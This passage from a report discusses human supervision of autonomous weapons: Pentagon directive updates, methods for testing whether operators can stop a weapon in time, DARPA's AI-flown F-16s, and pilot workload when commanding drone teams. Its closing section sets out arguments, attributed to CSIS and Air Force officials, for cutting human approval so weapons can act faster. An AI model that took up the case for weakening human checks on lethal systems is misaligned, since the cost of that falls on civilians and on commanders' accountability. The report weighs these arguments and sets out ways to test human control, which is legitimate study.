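The participants should be ordinary operators who have completed the standard training, since the requirements concern trained operators and the system's developers know too much about it to stand in for them. Testers should also include trials in which nothing is wrong, because an operator who shuts the weapon down at every odd reading would pass the third test but leave a base undefended.

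Testers can turn the definition into a time limit for an operator-supervised weapon. Suppose an interceptor will hit a friendly aircraft 20 seconds after launch. The operator takes 6 seconds to notice the launch, 8 to recognize the mistake and 2 to send the command to abort, and the interceptor takes 1 second to respond. The total is 17 seconds, which leaves a margin of 3. But if 17 seconds is the average, and the total varies with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the command will come too late about 23% of the time (assuming a normal distribution), a risk that testers can't calculate from the average alone.

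Proving high reliability takes many trials. To be 95% confident that operators stop the weapon in time in at least 95% of cases, testers would need 59 successes in a row. Most of those trials would have to be in simulators, with enough live trials to check that the simulator's delays and displays are realistic.

### Changes in 2026

As of March 2026, the directive's most recent update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum ordering a new version within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year after that. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable.

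In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It argued for tighter definitions because people often use "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. This confusion matters for control because an operator who believes a weapon will engage only selected targets has less reason to watch what it does next.

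*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger change. Under its proposal, the definition of an autonomous weapon would cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. The interface requirements would then clearly apply to that software. Testers would have to check whether a person at a command post can understand and stop a plan involving hundreds of drones, even if each drone has a working off switch.

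Congress may write its own requirements. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that tries to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give operators adequate monitoring data, include a fail-safe way to take manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

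Near misses would be especially useful, because accidents are too rare to show how often operators catch a mistake in time. Another provision would have the Pentagon study how AI affects how well people keep essential military skills. The loss of skills was one of Bainbridge's main concerns about automated plants. The bill's future was uncertain, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The draft also relies on the department's operational testing office, even though that year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds.

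### IMPACT and its baseline

The Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT control station was designed to let one person direct many unmanned vehicles without steering any of them. In its base-defense missions, the operator had air, ground and surface vehicles. To investigate a report of intruders, the operator called a play, and the software proposed which vehicles to send and which routes they should take. The operator could accept the proposal, change the vehicles or add constraints.

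Air Force researchers tested people with relevant military experience in simulated missions, comparing IMPACT with a baseline control station. Participants performed better with IMPACT on several measures. The comparison is more informative than a demonstration because it also shows how such operators perform without the new system. However, IMPACT combined plays with route planning, recommendations and new displays, so the comparison can't show how much the plays contributed.

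The experiment by Mercado and colleagues isolated the effect of the information that accompanies a recommendation, but it used a simplified version of the station and didn't test how many vehicles a person could manage. To isolate the effect of plays, researchers could give two groups the same planner and displays but let only one group use plays to command several vehicles at once. They would also need to make plays fail partway through, for example by having a vehicle drop out after the operator has turned to another task. Such failures matter because a play makes it quick to start a mission but may leave the operator knowing less about the individual vehicles when one needs help.

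### AI pilots with people on board

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) tested a simpler arrangement, in which AI software flew one aircraft with safety pilots on board who could switch the software off. The aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other planes. In September 2023, the AI flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the safety pilots didn't need to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

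The program did some of its research on trust in a different aircraft, an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat flew maneuvers as if an AI were in control. The pilot being tested sat behind and made decisions about a wider simulated battle. Sensors recorded this pilot's physical responses, and researchers planned to compare how much attention the pilot gave to the battle and to checking on the aircraft.

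Where a pilot looks is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because it shows whether the pilot stops monitoring the AI when given the chance. But it measures only how much the pilot relies on the AI, not whether that reliance is sensible. A pilot who ignores the AI for two minutes may have judged it correctly or may be about to miss a serious mistake. To find out, researchers would need to include both good and bad maneuvers and check whether pilots looked up and intervened more often during the bad ones.

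The next step was to put AI into more ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of several that the Air Force and DARPA have converted in the VENOM program. A kit connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot on board monitors the AI and can flip a switch to move between human and AI control.

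This is traded control with unusually good conditions for a takeover. The pilot can feel the aircraft turn, see outside and reach the controls immediately. Test pilots also expect problems, which probably makes their takeovers faster. Taking over can still be difficult, for example when the AI is flying a steep turn close to the ground and the pilot has to recognize the maneuver and continue or end it safely. Testers could measure how quickly the pilot flips the switch and how much altitude the aircraft loses afterward.

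The July announcement includes no measure of the pilots' trust or count of takeovers. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the program, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it. DARPA plans to use the F-16s to test several AI agents and then flights with more than one aircraft. The long-term aim is for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed planes, where no one on board could take control.

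### Drones that follow a fighter

The Air Force calls these planes collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). It has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside prototypes of both designs but did not control them.

That changed in early October, when the pilot of an F-22 directed a single FQ-44 prototype in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical directives, and the drone's software carried them out through maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force called the pilot a "quarterback," a comparison Adams also used for the commander of OFFSET's swarm.

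Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the first CCAs then took part in their largest evaluations to date. Using several aircraft lets testers study problems that can't arise with one drone, such as two drones needing attention at once or getting in each other's way. But the number of aircraft doesn't show how many one pilot controls.

On December 1, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, warned that the workload was a serious unsolved problem. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he described a "massive cognitive load" that was already overwhelming operators in general. Connecting more drones and sensors could make it worse. He wanted an interface like a phone's, which is simple to use even though the electronics inside are very complicated.

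The comparison is helpful for routine commands. But a phone's owner rarely needs to know which component is failing, while a pilot may need to know that a drone has lost a sensor before sending it to identify a target. A very simple screen could conflict with the directive's requirement for transparent status. One compromise would be to show only the drones' tasks in normal conditions and, when a sensor fails, to add which one it is and how its loss affects the mission.

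The Air Force hasn't made clear how many drones it expects each pilot to manage. Trevithick notes that past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. The calculation used for rovers shows how different these are. Suppose flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, and the pilot should be busy no more than 70% of the time. That leaves 20% for the drones. If each interaction takes 10 seconds, the drones would have to meet these conditions:

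| Drones per pilot | Share of time for each drone | Time each must run without attention | Wait for the last drone if all need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 2.5% | 6 minutes 30 seconds | 70 seconds |

The last column assumes that the pilot drops everything else to help. A drone flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour would cover about 19 kilometers in 70 seconds. Eight drones per pilot is therefore plausible only if they seldom need individual help. The ratio also depends on what else the pilot is doing, since a pilot who can manage eight drones on the way to a target may have no time for even one while evading a missile.

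The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during a mission. A pilot under attack could then pass a group of drones to someone less busy, but the new controller would need to learn what the drones were doing, what orders they had and which targets they were allowed to attack.

### From a demonstration to an evaluation

The October flight shows that an F-22 pilot can send directives to a drone in the air and that the drone can follow them. This was worth testing because radio links and software that work in a laboratory can fail in flight. However, one successful flight is weak evidence that the system is reliable.

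To evaluate how well pilots can supervise drones, researchers would need pilots who hadn't helped develop the system, and enough of them to separate the effect of the interface from the skill of individual pilots. Each pilot could fly similar missions with no drones, three drones and eight drones, in varying order. Researchers would need the missions without drones to tell whether the drones improved the results or distracted the pilot from flying. To test the value of high-level directives, they could add missions in which the pilot commands each drone in more detail.

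Some missions should include failures that pilots don't expect. One drone might stop responding, another might report a friendly aircraft as hostile, and a third might carry out a directive in a way the pilot didn't intend. Researchers would record how long the pilot took to notice, whether the correction worked, and what happened to the fighter and the other drones in the meantime. The most revealing missions could be those where the drones did well but the pilot lost track of a threat to the fighter.

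Flying all of this with real aircraft would be expensive and sometimes unsafe. Cropsey wants pilots to make their errors in a virtual version of the battle before anyone's life is at risk, and a simulator lets them fail repeatedly. A smaller number of live flights could then show whether the same problems occur when pilots are under physical strain and radio links are unreliable.

### Approval at high speed

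In warning about workload, Cropsey also argued for speed. He wants pilots to make "faster, better, more lethal decisions," and to observe, choose and act well before an opponent can. He added that speed needed a direction and shouldn't become reckless. To achieve this, he would have the data processed before it reaches the pilot, so that the remaining decision is simple.

CSIS goes further, arguing that people won't be able to process all the data from future battles or keep up with their pace. It adds that most drones depend on a constant radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. A force that requires a person's approval at every step could lose its drones or act too late. Caution also has a drawback, since Russia is already learning from its use of autonomous drones in Ukraine.

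The directive partly allows for this by exempting some operator-supervised weapons from the senior review. These weapons must defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and must target equipment rather than people. They still have to meet the requirements for interfaces and testing. But Patriot crews were carrying out this kind of defense when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, so the case for automatic action is strongest in the same situations where a hurried decision is most dangerous.

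Critics of rapid approval say that a person with a few seconds and no independent information only appears to decide. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and therefore going to war easier too. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, is less worried about the new version because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the central role of human judgment into law.

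A high rate of attacks doesn't prove that human approval was a formality. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but seven people working at any given time could give each attack a separate ten-minute review. More time doesn't guarantee a good review. Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility in data that was reportedly outdated. A reviewer who checked the target against the same data could have spent an hour on it and still approved the strike.

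Militaries could test how well operators screen a machine's recommendations by inserting known mistakes into exercises. Suppose operators see 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. If they reject 2 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 180 right ones, they have rejected 10% of each, so they aren't telling right from wrong. If another minute lets them reject 14 of the wrong ones and only 9 of the right ones, the extra time is helping them tell the difference. Commanders could then compare that benefit with the harm a minute's delay would do in each kind of mission.

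When there is too little time for a useful review, people can exercise judgment earlier. A commander might spend 20 minutes deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what, instead of giving an operator five seconds to approve each shot. This allows more thought, but the decision becomes outdated if civilians enter the area after the weapon is active. The limits on time and area therefore have to be tight enough that the commander's information is still accurate when the weapon fires.
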